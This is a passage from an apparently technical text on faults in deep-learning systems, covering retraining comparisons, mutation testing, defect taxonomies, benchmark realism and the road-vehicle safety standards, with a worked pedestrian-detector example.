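This can happen even when the fault is obvious. Jahangirova and colleagues describe another Stack Overflow question, about a network that recognised handwritten digits with an accuracy of 10%. According to the accepted answer, the code rescaled the training labels instead of the test data, probably because of a typing mistake, and correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. A model that always answers "seven" would also score about 10%, but it would get every seven right. If the corrected model misreads a single seven, it is not strictly more correct than the model that always answers "seven".

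The analyst could instead treat groups of weights as the features. A large network has far more weights than a test has pictures, so for almost any picture that the detector gets wrong, some adjustment of the weights would probably correct the mistake without changing the output for any other picture in the test. Every layer big enough to allow such an adjustment would then be a fault on that test, including most layers of an excellent detector that makes one mistake. At this level the definition may count too many things as faults, and developers can't learn from any of them what to do differently next time.

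### Retraining and comparing

In practice, analysts still test a part by replacing it, but they don't require every input to do at least as well as before. They compare the models' average performance instead, and they train each version several times because accuracy varies by chance. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, point out that accuracy may drop when developers retrain an unchanged system. A training run usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs with the same setup give different models. Analysts therefore need to know how much scores vary without a change before they can attribute a lower score to one.

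The comparison has five steps.

1. Choose one ingredient, such as the labels or the learning rate, and a replacement for it.
2. Train the original recipe several times, with different random choices each time.
3. Train the changed recipe the same number of times, keeping everything else the same.
4. Measure every model on the same test set.
5. Check whether the gap between the two averages is large compared with the spread within each group.

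An analyst can use experience or a tool to choose which part to test. Morovati and colleagues built a tool called FL4Deep, which collects information from the code and the training run and uses rules to rank possible faults. On 100 faulty scripts, its accuracy was 84% for faults in the data and 69% for faults in the loss function. The analyst can then retrain the model to test what the ranking suggests.

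Suppose that the detector finds too few pedestrians at dusk, and that the developers suspect two ingredients. The learning rate, which sets how far each step of training moves the weights, may be too high. Or the damaged files may have removed the boxes from many dusk photographs. They train ten models with the original recipe, ten with a lower learning rate and ten with the boxes restored. In each group the share of pedestrians found has a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With s for the standard deviation and n for the number of runs in each group, the uncertainty of a gap between two averages (its standard error) is

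SE = s · √(2/n) = 0.6 · √(2/10) ≈ 0.27 points.

A gap must exceed about 2.1 standard errors, or 0.56 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the gap divided by the standard deviation. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the change makes no difference.

| Recipe | Average share found | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | Cohen's d | p-value |
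|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.0% | | | | |
| Lower learning rate | 91.3% | 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Boxes restored | 94.2% | 3.2 | 2.6 to 3.8 | 5.3 | below one in a billion |

The gap of 0.3 is not evidence that the learning rate was a fault, because two single runs of the same recipe would differ by at least that much about 72% of the time. The lower rate may still help a little, since ten runs per group would detect a true effect of 0.3 points only about 18% of the time. The developers would need about 64 runs per group to detect it 80% of the time. The gap of 3.2 is strong evidence that the missing boxes reduced the share of people found.

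The missing boxes are a fault because the developers required a box around every pedestrian and the files no longer met that requirement. Evidence that the missing boxes made the detector worse is not enough by itself. Twice as many photographs, or a larger network, might have raised the share just as much, and few people would call a network faulty merely because a larger one does better. The analyst also needs to show that a required condition was broken, as in the definition by Zhang and colleagues.

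The averages also don't explain why the detector missed a particular person. To find out, the developers can run all the models on the same picture. If nine of the ten original models miss a certain cyclist pushing her bicycle, and only one of the ten trained on restored boxes does, the missing boxes are probably to blame. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 900 such comparisons. But if only the deployed model misses her, the miss is probably an accident of one training run, and no part of the training recipe is clearly at fault.

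Jahangirova and colleagues used a strict form of the comparison to check faults that developers had reported and fixed. They ran the faulty and fixed versions 20 times each. For faults reported as poor performance rather than a crash, the worst fixed run had to do at least as well as the best faulty run, and the difference had to be statistically significant with a non-negligible effect size. They reproduced 12 of the 29 faults they tried from the Defects4ML benchmark. In nine cases the difference between the versions was not significant, and in two the "repaired" version did worse. Some fixes may have seemed to work for a developer only because of a lucky run, although differences between the original setting and the benchmark could also explain such results.

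Changing one ingredient at a time can miss faults that act together, like the start and end of the loop. The faults that Jahangirova and colleagues analysed had 1.8 components each on average, and one had 13. Changing everything at once doesn't show which change mattered. One benchmark's version of the digit recogniser corrected the typing mistake but also changed two activation functions (the functions that layers apply to their results) and the number of examples per training step, so comparing results before and after can't show how much the typing mistake mattered. The developers could train every combination of the suspected changes, but four changes already require 16 recipes, each with its own set of runs.

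Cost also limits the method. Ten runs of a small detector are affordable, but hardly anyone could pay for ten of a large language model.

### Mutation testing

Researchers use the same comparison in reverse to check whether a test set is good enough to reveal faults. In ordinary mutation testing, a tool makes small artificial changes to a program, and each changed copy is called a mutant. A test detects the seeded fault, or "kills" the mutant, if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. A test suite that kills few mutants probably misses real faults too.

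Early tools for neural networks applied this idea too directly. According to Jahangirova and Tonella, the tool DeepMutation counted a mutant as killed if the mutant got even one test input wrong. But retraining a network with no seeded fault may well change whether it gets a given input right.

In *DeepCrime* (2021), Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella define statistically when a test set detects a fault introduced on purpose. They derived 35 kinds of change from three studies of real faults and built 24 of them into a tool, also named DeepCrime. The tool can, for example, delete part of the training data, mislabel some examples or replace the loss function. It makes the change before training, then trains the original and the changed version, called the mutant, 20 times each. The test set detects the change, or "kills" the mutant, if the accuracies of the two groups differ with a p-value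 below 0.05 and a Cohen's d of at least 0.5.

The lower learning rate in the dusk example would fail this rule because it reaches a d of 0.5 but its p-value is not low enough. With 20 runs per group, the second condition, on d, has almost no effect because any significant difference has a d of at least about 0.6, under the usual assumption that results are normally distributed. It begins to matter only above roughly 30 runs per group, when smaller differences can be significant.

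DeepCrime calculates a mutation score for each kind of change by comparing the test set with the training set, to which the model should be most sensitive. In an example from Humbatova and colleagues, the training set reveals deletions of 5% to 99% of the data, but the test set reveals only those of 25% or more. The score is (99 − 25) ÷ (99 − 5), or about 0.79. A low score is a reason to improve the test set before relying on it to show that a model has no serious fault.

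The yes-or-no verdict is less stable than it looks. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) trained 200 copies of an unchanged digit recogniser, and 200 more for each of five amounts of deleted training data. They then repeatedly drew 20 models from each of two groups and applied DeepCrime's rule.

| Training data deleted | How often the rule reported a mutant |
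|---|---|
| none | 6% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 9% | 45% |
| 12% | 47% |
| 19% | 85% |
| 31% | 100% |

The false alarms in the first row are close to the 5% that the significance threshold allows by design. The middle rows are more troubling because two teams testing for the same fault with the same data would often reach opposite verdicts. Tambon and colleagues propose reporting the probability of detection instead. Analysts can also calculate the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. According to *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), the researchers who introduced the statistical rule also excluded mutants with power below 0.8. An analyst who finds no significant difference should work out how large a fault the comparison could have missed.

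### How closely seeded faults resemble real ones

Mutation testing of ordinary programs assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so small artificial changes resemble their mistakes. It also assumes that tests that catch simple mistakes tend to catch complicated ones. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) argues that such assumptions don't carry over to machine learning without further thought. A wrong label is a small change to one file, but its effect on the model depends on all the other training examples.

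Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested how closely mutants, which are systems with deliberately seeded faults, resemble systems with real ones. They used 86 real faults, 19 in data and 67 in training programs, and made the mutants from the repaired version of each system. One tool, DeepCrime, changed the data or the program before training, and another, DeepMutation++, changed the trained network, for instance by adding noise to its weights. They trained each system five times and recorded, for every test input, how often the repaired model got it right while the faulty model or the mutant got it wrong.

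They compared these records with two measures. Coupling is the share of a mutant's detections that are shared with the real fault. Overlap is the shared detections divided by all detections of either one. If 100 test pictures always reveal the mutant, 200 always reveal the real fault and 50 always reveal both, the coupling is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 and the overlap is 50 ÷ 250 = 0.2.

These invented figures are close to what the study found for DeepCrime. Most of DeepCrime's types of change had a median coupling above 0.5, and the highest was about 0.6. Their median overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. Changes to finished networks did worse, with median overlaps below 0.2. DeepCrime's mutants had the higher typical overlap for 64 of the 86 faults. Both methods matched data faults less well than program faults, so they are less useful to someone who mainly suspects the labels.

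The overlaps are low partly because of the study's design. Ahmed and colleagues compared each real fault with every mutant the tool could make for that system, so a fault in the loss function was also compared with mutants that changed the batch size. Some individual mutants of training programs came very close to the real fault, but someone testing a new system doesn't know which mutants those are. A high mutation score is therefore moderate evidence that a test set will reveal real faults, and weak evidence about which inputs will reveal them.

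Jahangirova and colleagues judged that DeepCrime's changes, combined where necessary, could reproduce only 62 of 305 benchmark faults, or 20%. Excluding two collections that the tool was not built to handle raises the share to 43%. Both percentages depend on how well the benchmarks represent real faults, which is in doubt.

Seeding faults before training is more realistic but takes much longer. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026), Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which DeepCrime needed more than 123 hours for one small digit recogniser. They cut the number of mutants by up to 55.6%, while keeping typical quality about the same, by dropping the settings that produced easily detected or unrealistic mutants. *MuFF* (2025) describes a tool that avoids retraining by altering finished networks, and uses DeepCrime's rule for detection. In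 their 2025 study of realism, Ahmed and colleagues report that the tool produces mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime, but they did not include it in their comparison with real faults.

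## Classifying faults in code, data and training

Developers can record the kind of each fault they find. A few hundred records may show, for instance, that most of a company's faults come from its labelling, and a list of known kinds can serve as a checklist for the next project. Software engineers have classified defects this way for decades. Their categories suit the program that trains a model but barely cover faults in the data the model learns from.

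### Classical schemes

Boris Beizer's taxonomy, which appeared in a 1990 book on software testing according to the overview *Bug Taxonomies*, gives each kind of bug a four-digit number. In 3222, the 3 stands for structural bugs, and the later digits specify processing, the evaluation of expressions and arithmetic. A plus sign in place of a minus sign is bug 3222.1, a wrong operator. A 9 at the end means "other". Vallespir, Grazioli and Herbert compared six classical schemes in *A Framework to Evaluate Defect Taxonomies* and found that only Beizer's was certain to have a place for every defect, because it includes an "other" category. But its categories overlap, so two people may file the same bug under different numbers.

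In its *Standard Classification for Software Anomalies*, the professional association IEEE (2010) tells organisations to record 18 attributes of each defect. One is the defect's type, such as data, interface or logic. Another is its mode, which is "wrong", "missing" or "extra". A third is the insertion activity, the stage of work at which the defect arose, such as requirements, design or coding.

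At IBM, programmers classified each defect by how they had corrected it. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) list eight types in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*: function, interface, checking, assignment, timing, build, documentation and algorithm. They argue that programmers can offer opinions about where a defect came from, but they know how they corrected it because they have just done the work. Each type is also associated with a stage of development. In one pilot, "function" defects, which require a formal design change, rose to almost half of all defects in the last test period. They concluded that the team needed to review its design again rather than test harder.

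A training program is ordinary code, so much of the existing classification of software defects applies to it. If one module passes pictures to another in the wrong format, both IEEE and Chillarege and colleagues would call it an interface defect. The digit recogniser whose code rescaled the labels instead of the test data probably had an incorrect variable name, which IEEE lists as an example of the type "data".

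However, IEEE uses this type for defects in how a program defines, initialises or uses its variables, so it does not cover a training photograph with a missing box. IEEE's broader general definition of a defect covers any imperfection in a work product that does not meet its requirements. That could include the photograph, and its mode would be "missing". Since the sample types are optional, a company could add one for training data, but it would have to work out the subdivisions itself.

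The IBM scheme has a deeper problem because it classifies faults by how they were corrected. Lai, Simmons and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analysis of real bugs in open-source Machine Learning projects*, point out that developers who resolve an issue by retraining may not change any code or configuration. None of the scheme's eight types covers a correction such as collecting 3,000 more photographs.

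A learning rate that is too high counts as an assignment defect, because the programmer corrects a single value, but this classification is misleading. Chillarege and colleagues expect code inspections and early tests to catch assignment defects. An inspector who reads "learning rate = 0.01" can't tell whether the value is too high without training the model, because no design document contains the right value.

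Few companies use the full schemes even for ordinary software. Wagner wrote in *Defect Classification and Defect Types Revisited* (2008) that none had become common practice and that projects often record only a defect's impact or severity. IEEE made its defect classification standard inactive in March 2020.

### A taxonomy of deep-learning faults

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) presented the most widely used fault taxonomy for trained networks. They built it from the bottom up because they thought the field was too young for a ready-made list of classes. Some of them later built the mutation tool DeepCrime.

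The study covered 1,059 artefacts about programs that use one of three popular frameworks: 477 Stack Overflow discussions, 271 GitHub issues and proposed changes, and 311 completed changes on GitHub. At least two people labelled each artefact with the cause of the problem. Only 149 artefacts concerned a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners, lasting 37 minutes on average, produced another 226 fault descriptions. The 375 faults fall into 92 specific types under five top categories.

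The category "Model" covers the structure of the network. One interviewee's team had assumed that each main part of its network needed at least four layers, but got better results with half as many. "Tensors and inputs" covers tensors (arrays of numbers) with the wrong shape, type or format. An interviewee's program loaded its data with the channels first instead of last, but ran without an error message.

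"Training" is the largest category and covers faults in the learning rate and other settings, the loss, the quality and preparation of the data, and the testing of the finished model. One developer had to find a more balanced loss because the model predicted one class very well and the others badly. "GPU usage" covers faults in using the graphics processors that do most of the calculation, such as referring to the wrong processor. "API" covers faults in using a framework's functions, such as a call that is missing or in the wrong place.

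To check the result, Humbatova and colleagues asked 21 other developers whether they had ever met each of 15 groups of faults. At least half had met 13 of the groups. More developers had met problems with training data (95%) than any other group. Among those who rated these problems, 61% called them critical and 78% said they took a lot of effort to fix. Wrong tensor shapes had affected 67% of developers, but 71% of the ratings described the effort to fix them as low. The survey is good evidence that these faults occur but weak evidence of how often, since a developer who had met a fault once in seven years also answered yes.

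### What developers post and what they mention in interviews

The taxonomy would look quite different without the interviews. In the mined artefacts, Humbatova and colleagues never found "not enough training data" as the cause of a problem, but it came up 14 times in the interviews. The table compares some of the most frequent types.

| Fault type | Mined artefacts | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tensor shape | 21 | 5 |
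| Wrong shape of input data for a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong use of the framework's functions | 10 | 0 |
| Missing preprocessing | 11 | 22 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |

Of the 92 leaf types, 27 came only from interviews. Programmers post on a forum when they hope a stranger can spot the mistake in a few lines of code, so a problem such as a shortage of training images is less likely to appear there. Jahangirova and colleagues observe that developers often upload a model's code to GitHub only once the model performs well, so the faults they corrected earlier don't appear there either.

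The interviews are also biased, because after an open question about problems and bugs, the interviewers asked specifically about training data, model structure, settings, the loss and hardware. The counts therefore show that mining misses data faults, but not that a lack of data is more common than a wrong tensor shape. The list is probably incomplete, because Humbatova and colleagues stopped labelling artefacts once a round produced no new groups of faults, even though it produced 13 new leaf types.

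It is also doubtful whether some leaf types, such as too little data or too many layers, count as faults, since the developers may not have broken any requirement.

### Faults inside and outside the learned component

Humbatova and colleagues left out ordinary programming mistakes, which were the great majority in the projects they searched. They inspected a random sample of 100 bug reports and fixes from GitHub, and 97 had nothing to do with deep learning. Anyone responsible for a whole delivery vehicle also has to deal with such mistakes.

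For *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) checked 300 projects by hand, kept the 40 that contained a learned component, and sampled 386 reported issues and fixes. Of these, 158 were not real bugs, for example because a user had misunderstood something. Of the 228 real bugs, 109 affected the learned component and 119 affected only other parts.

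This division depends on a bug's effect as well as its location. Morovati and colleagues count a problem in a server's output channel as a machine-learning bug because it disrupted the model's interactive learning. The boundary was hard to draw. When three of them first sorted 40 issues independently, their agreement score was only 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.90 after they agreed on a criterion.

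By this count, 48% of the real bugs affected the learned component. Morovati and colleagues cite an estimate that such components take only about 10% of development time, and conclude that they are more prone to error. But the share was 72% in projects built with the framework PyTorch (83 of 115 bugs) and 15% in those built with Keras (8 of 54), and Humbatova and colleagues found 3 in 100. These differences suggest that the share depends mostly on which projects researchers select and where they draw the boundary, so a company can't assume that half of its own bugs will be in the model.

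The comparison of repairs is more informative because it covers both kinds of bug in the same projects. Fixing bugs in the learned component took more separate code changes, with a medium-sized difference. It also took more changed lines and more people, but these differences were small. The number of changed files did not differ significantly.

Morovati and colleagues also tried to place the 109 bugs in the five top categories. About 53% belonged under "Training", almost the same share as in the original taxonomy. Nine bugs fitted none of the categories, because they arose when developers saved, loaded, deployed, ran or monitored a trained model. Lai and colleagues had predicted, in a plan for a similar study, that no new categories would emerge.

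Earlier categories miss many of the faults in newer kinds of network. In *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied 555 faults in networks that use attention, a mechanism that weights the parts of an input by their relevance to one another and that large language models rely on. Only 27.6% of the faults fitted the categories of Humbatova and colleagues, and 20.4% were ordinary programming mistakes. Jahan and colleagues created seven new categories for the remaining 52%.

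That figure probably overstates how outdated the older taxonomy is. In one example from Jahan and colleagues, a language model reuses stored results from earlier text but fails to update the positions of the new words, so it computes wrong attention weights without any warning. They concede that this fault belongs under "Model" in the older taxonomy, but complain that a developer can't tell from the label where to look. The five categories can still cover many such faults, but developers of language models need finer subdivisions.

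### How real the benchmark faults are

Humbatova and colleagues classified what developers had written or told them, so their taxonomy is only as reliable as those reports. Researchers usually cannot check such reports by running the programs. While building the Defects4ML benchmark, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022), in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, could reproduce only about 5.3% of the GitHub bugs they reviewed and 3.3% of those from Stack Overflow.

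Benchmarks should be the best evidence, since each entry is meant to pair a faulty program with a corrected one. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025), a survey of defect collections, counts 14 for machine learning. Jahangirova and colleagues examined 490 faults from five benchmarks. They excluded 185, many because the source was missing or the entry was a how-to question. In seven cases, the "faulty" and "fixed" programs were identical or differed only in variable names or print statements. They tested the other 305 faults against four conditions.

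| Condition | Faults that met it | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty code matches its source | 161 (52.8%) | a network with 9 outputs became one with 3,557 |
| The fix matches its source | 222 (72.8%) | the fix for the digit recogniser included changes nobody had suggested |
| The training data match the source | 219 (71.8%) | the benchmark's makers rearranged a list of correct answers and used it as the whole data set |
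| The training data are realistic | 130 (42.6%) | every training example consisted only of ones or only of zeros |
| All four conditions | 47 (15.4%) | |

The other 258 faults may still have happened, despite the low total. In the ones-and-zeros example, the benchmark's makers had faithfully copied what a developer posted. About 84% of the faults came from Stack Overflow, where posts often lack the full code or the data, so someone had to fill the gaps. But once a benchmark's makers have changed the network, the data and the fix, the fault is closer to the artificial ones used in mutation testing than to a developer's mistake. Four of the five benchmarks also came from researchers who needed faults to evaluate their own tools, which risks unconscious bias.

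Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce the realistic faults. For one benchmark of tensor-shape faults, they dropped the two conditions about training data, because such a fault normally crashes the program whatever values the tensor holds. This raised the number of candidates from 47 to 90. They reproduced 49 of these, and 46 behaved consistently over 20 runs. Outdated software versions accounted for 19 of the failed attempts. The overall rate of 54% depends heavily on the relaxed rule, since 29 of the 49 successes came from the tensor-shape benchmark. They reproduced only 20 of the other 46 candidates.

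The benchmarks also contain an odd mix of faults. A missing layer was the third most common type, yet in the survey by Humbatova and colleagues only 24% of developers had ever encountered a missing, redundant or wrong layer. Morovati and colleagues deliberately left data faults out of Defects4ML, the benchmark with the most realistic entries, so the evidence is thinnest for the faults that developers rated as the most serious. An analyst can use the taxonomy with some confidence as a checklist, but should not treat the counts as probabilities, for example when scoring occurrence in an FMEA.

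### Classical and learned-system classes compared

The table below lists three classical fault classes and six for learned systems. The classical classes follow IEEE and Chillarege and colleagues. The rest follow Humbatova and colleagues, except for "saving and deployment", which covers bugs that Morovati and colleagues could not place. The entries describe typical cases.

| Class | Where the fault sits | When it enters | How it shows | What repairs it |
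|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: requirements | specification | before design | the system does what the document requires but not what people need | a new requirement, and changes to everything that relied on the old one |
| Classical: logic | source code | design or coding | the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur | a code change |
| Classical: interface | boundary between two modules | design or coding | a crash or garbled values | a code change on one side |
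| Learned: tensors and inputs | code that prepares arrays for the model | coding | usually a crash, sometimes only low accuracy | a code change, plus retraining if the model learned from wrong arrays |
| Learned: API and GPU usage | calls to the framework or processor | coding | a crash, slow training or low accuracy | a code change, sometimes plus retraining |
| Learned: model | number, type and order of layers | design of the network | low accuracy or unstable training | a new structure and retraining |
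| Learned: settings and loss | configuration of the training run | before training | low accuracy, or some classes much worse than others | a new setting or loss and retraining |
| Learned: training data | examples and labels | collection, labelling, preparation or storage | mistakes concentrated on certain kinds of input | corrected or additional examples and retraining |
| Learned: saving and deployment | stored or converted model | after training | good results in the test but not in the product | a new conversion, usually without retraining |

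Three faults in the pedestrian detector show how to classify faults. For the first, suppose that the vehicle's camera software delivers the colours of each picture in the order blue, green, red, but the training photographs had red first. The program doesn't crash, because the array has the right shape, but the detector misses more people than it did in the test. This is an interface defect in the classical scheme and a wrong input in the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues. Under either classification, a programmer can repair the fault by changing the colour order in the code, without changing the weights.

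The disk defect that removed boxes from the dusk photographs caused a fault in the training data. The fault arose during storage, after labellers had drawn the boxes correctly, so better labelling instructions would not have prevented it. The developers have to restore the files, retrain the detector, test it again and install the new weights before any vehicle on the road benefits.

The third fault is in the requirement, which defines a pedestrian as "a person walking, running or standing" and so led the detector to overlook a woman in a wheelchair. The symptom alone would suggest a fault in the training data, because the misses are concentrated on one group of people. The analyst can distinguish the two faults by comparing the labels with the written definition. If the definition includes wheelchair users but their boxes are missing, the data are at fault. Here the labels follow the definition,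 so the requirement is at fault. Relabelling the data would not help, because the labellers would apply the same definition.

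## Handling hazards that arise when no part is broken

A detector can miss a person even though its code works, its labels are right and nobody has noticed a mistake in its requirements. After rain, for example, low sun can reflect off the wet road into the delivery vehicle's camera. The camera works and the network computes exactly what its weights specify, but the detector returns no box for a woman on the crossing. Road-vehicle engineers have a separate standard for such hazards, and under it their cause does not count as a fault.

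### Three standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction may come from a random hardware fault or a systematic one, such as a counter like the 787's. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) quote the standard's definition of malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". They point out that this approach implicitly assumes that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

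ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is for systems that may be dangerous even when no part is broken. Its introduction explains that a system that relies on sensors can have none of the faults in ISO 26262 and still behave dangerously. For example, it may perceive its surroundings wrongly or react badly to small variations in its input. ISO adds that this is particularly relevant to machine learning.

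A functional insufficiency causes such behaviour. It can be an insufficiency of specification, as when the requirements leave out wheelchair users, or a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit such as the range of a radar. An insufficiency does no harm until particular circumstances, called a triggering condition, expose it. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

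ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies" in the AI elements of a vehicle. Output insufficiencies are wrong outputs, such as a missed pedestrian. An August 2024 draft adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. The draft also applies to some AI systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO has since marked the published document for revision.

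Engineers who use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 have to decide which standard covers each possible cause of a hazard. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) describes sorting 103 scenarios from a systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions instead of failed parts. Of these, 55 could involve triggering conditions as ISO 21448 defines them. The others mainly concerned faults in control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers.

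### From rain glare to a hazard

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) explains the chain of cause and effect behind ISO 21448. The case of the woman who was missed on the crossing illustrates each link.

1. The functional insufficiency is a limit of the detector, which finds few people when reflections wash out the contrast in a picture.
2. The triggering condition is the combination of low sun, a wet road and a woman in a pale coat.
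3. The detector's output is wrong, because it contains no box for her.
4. The vehicle behaves hazardously by failing to brake.
5. This becomes a hazardous event because she is in the vehicle's path. On an empty road, the same failure to brake would be harmless.
6. Harm follows if the vehicle hits her. She may still be able to jump aside.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that a single missed detection is not necessarily dangerous, because the vehicle can make up for it by braking harder afterwards. In this example, the vehicle travels at 5 metres per second, the woman is 20 metres ahead and the camera takes 30 pictures a second. If the vehicle needs 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is

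5 · 0.2 + 5² ÷ (2 · 4) ≈ 4.1 metres.

The detector can therefore miss her for almost 16 metres, or about 95 pictures in a row, before a collision becomes unavoidable. If it missed one picture in ten at random, it would practically never miss 95 in a row. But glare lasts for seconds, so it causes misses in many consecutive pictures. An average miss rate per picture doesn't show whether the misses are consecutive, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest specifying dangerous patterns of errors instead, such as the total time for which the detector loses an obstacle as the vehicle approaches it.

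### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous for the system and whether the developers know about them. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the resulting grid, shown here with examples for the delivery vehicle.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | a dry street at noon, where tests went well | glare from a wet road, once a test has revealed the misses |
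| Unknown | a carnival costume that nobody tested but the detector can handle | a man behind a large mirror he is carrying, whom nobody tested and the detector misses |

The developers try to reduce both hazardous groups. They first decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, change the system where necessary, and test it. Tests of known scenarios show whether the changes worked. To find unknown scenarios, the developers have to explore, for instance by driving long distances on ordinary roads. Discovering the glare problem moves it from the unknown group to the known one, but pedestrians are no safer until somebody acts on it.

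Exploration works poorly when there are very many hazards and each is very rare, a pattern that Koopman and Widen call heavy-tailed. If there were 10,000 kinds of hazardous scenario, and a vehicle met each kind once in 10 million kilometres on average, it would meet one of them about every 1,000 kilometres. A test drive of 1 million kilometres would reveal about 950 of the kinds (10,000 · (1 − e^(−0.1))). Even if the developers dealt with all of these perfectly, the vehicle would meet one of the others about every 1,100 kilometres.

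*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of an insufficiency that remained after researchers improved a driving system's perception. The first figure in those researchers' study showed a partly hidden pedestrian whom the improved system had not identified. Hanselaar and colleagues conclude that unknown insufficiencies will remain after any affordable period of development.

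### Where insufficiencies come from

Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) adapts the chain of Avizienis and colleagues to trained models. Limits of the training data or of the network's design cause an insufficiency in the model. Certain inputs expose this insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output. The software that processes the output may catch the mistake, for example by comparing the output with the radar data. If it doesn't, the system fails.

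The later *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) takes a similar approach but traces insufficiencies further back, to three sources of complexity.

- The environment is complex and unpredictable. Nobody can list everything that may appear on a street.
- The task is ambiguous. A human driver uses context to decide whether somebody at the kerb is about to cross, and the developers have to hand this decision to a system that lacks the same understanding.
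- The system is complex too. Its behaviour comes from interactions between its parts, other machines and people, and engineers can't predict it from the parts alone.

Insufficiencies of specification occur because people's intentions for the system are more varied than any specification they can write. Performance insufficiencies occur when the model doesn't suit the task. A network that is too simple for pedestrian detection will ignore relevant patterns, while one that is too complex for its task may learn accidental details of the training data. Such models may respond unpredictably to new inputs, or differently to nearly identical ones.

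This account is a conceptual argument, and nobody has tested it by measuring complexity and counting the insufficiencies that result. It can still help in choosing a remedy. For example, a company can simplify the environment by restricting its vehicles to one quiet suburb, without changing the model's weights. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* (Burton and Herd, 2023) also argues that complexity limits how well anyone can show that a learned function is safe, so a company may be unable to prove that a detector is safe enough even when it is.

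### Distribution shift

Whether a detector is acceptable depends on the people it meets as well as on its weights. Burton writes this as a condition on probabilities. Let P(i) be the probability of meeting input i in use. Let A be the set of inputs that satisfy the developers' assumptions about the environment, and G the set for which the output meets the safety requirement. The system is acceptably safe if

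Σ P(i) over inputs in both A and G ÷ Σ P(i) over inputs in A ≥ AC,

where AC is the agreed minimum share of satisfactory outputs. The probabilities P(i) describe the world, so the share can fall even though nobody has changed the model. A difference between the inputs met in use and those used in training is a distribution shift, and a possible source of harm that comes from it is a distributional hazard.

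In an invented example, the detector misses 0.05% of pedestrians in ordinary light and 2% in wet glare. The contract allows it to miss 0.1% overall. In the town where the developers collected their photographs and tested the detector, glare affects 1% of pedestrians, so the overall rate is

0.99 · 0.05% + 0.01 · 2% ≈ 0.07%,

and the detector passes. On a rainy coast where glare affects 10% of pedestrians, the same calculation gives about 0.25%, or two and a half times the limit. The detector is acceptable wherever glare affects fewer than about 2.6% of pedestrians.

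A shift can also bring inputs that were rare or absent in training. Koopman and Widen describe a data set with too few people in yellow clothes. A model trained on it might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as somebody directing traffic, or even as a person. Reweighting the test results would not reveal this problem if the test also contained nobody in yellow.

### Underspecification

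Even without a shift in the data, a test may not distinguish models that will later behave differently. One pedestrian detector may rely mostly on people's outlines and another on the contrast between their clothes and the road. Both cues work on ordinary photographs, so the detectors get equal scores. In wet glare, the second detector misses people whom the first still finds. Researchers call this problem underspecification, a term popularized by a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues.

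Underspecification occurs when the training data and the test don't contain enough information to determine which of many possible models the developers will get. It differs from an insufficiency of specification because it can occur even when the written requirements are complete. For example, developers might train ten pedestrian detectors that differ only in their random starting weights, and each might miss between 15 and 20 of 20,000 pedestrians in the ordinary test. When shown 1,000 pedestrians in wet glare, the best of the ten might miss 12 and the worst 95. The ordinary test would give the developers no reason to install one rather than the other.

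No part of the recipe is clearly at fault, as with a miss that occurs in only one training run. The developers can choose better among the ten models by testing them under unusual conditions, but only if they think to include glare. Burton lists underspecification among the causes of missed pedestrians and recommends a balanced training set and a comparison with other sensors while the vehicle is driving.

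### How often engineers find no malfunction

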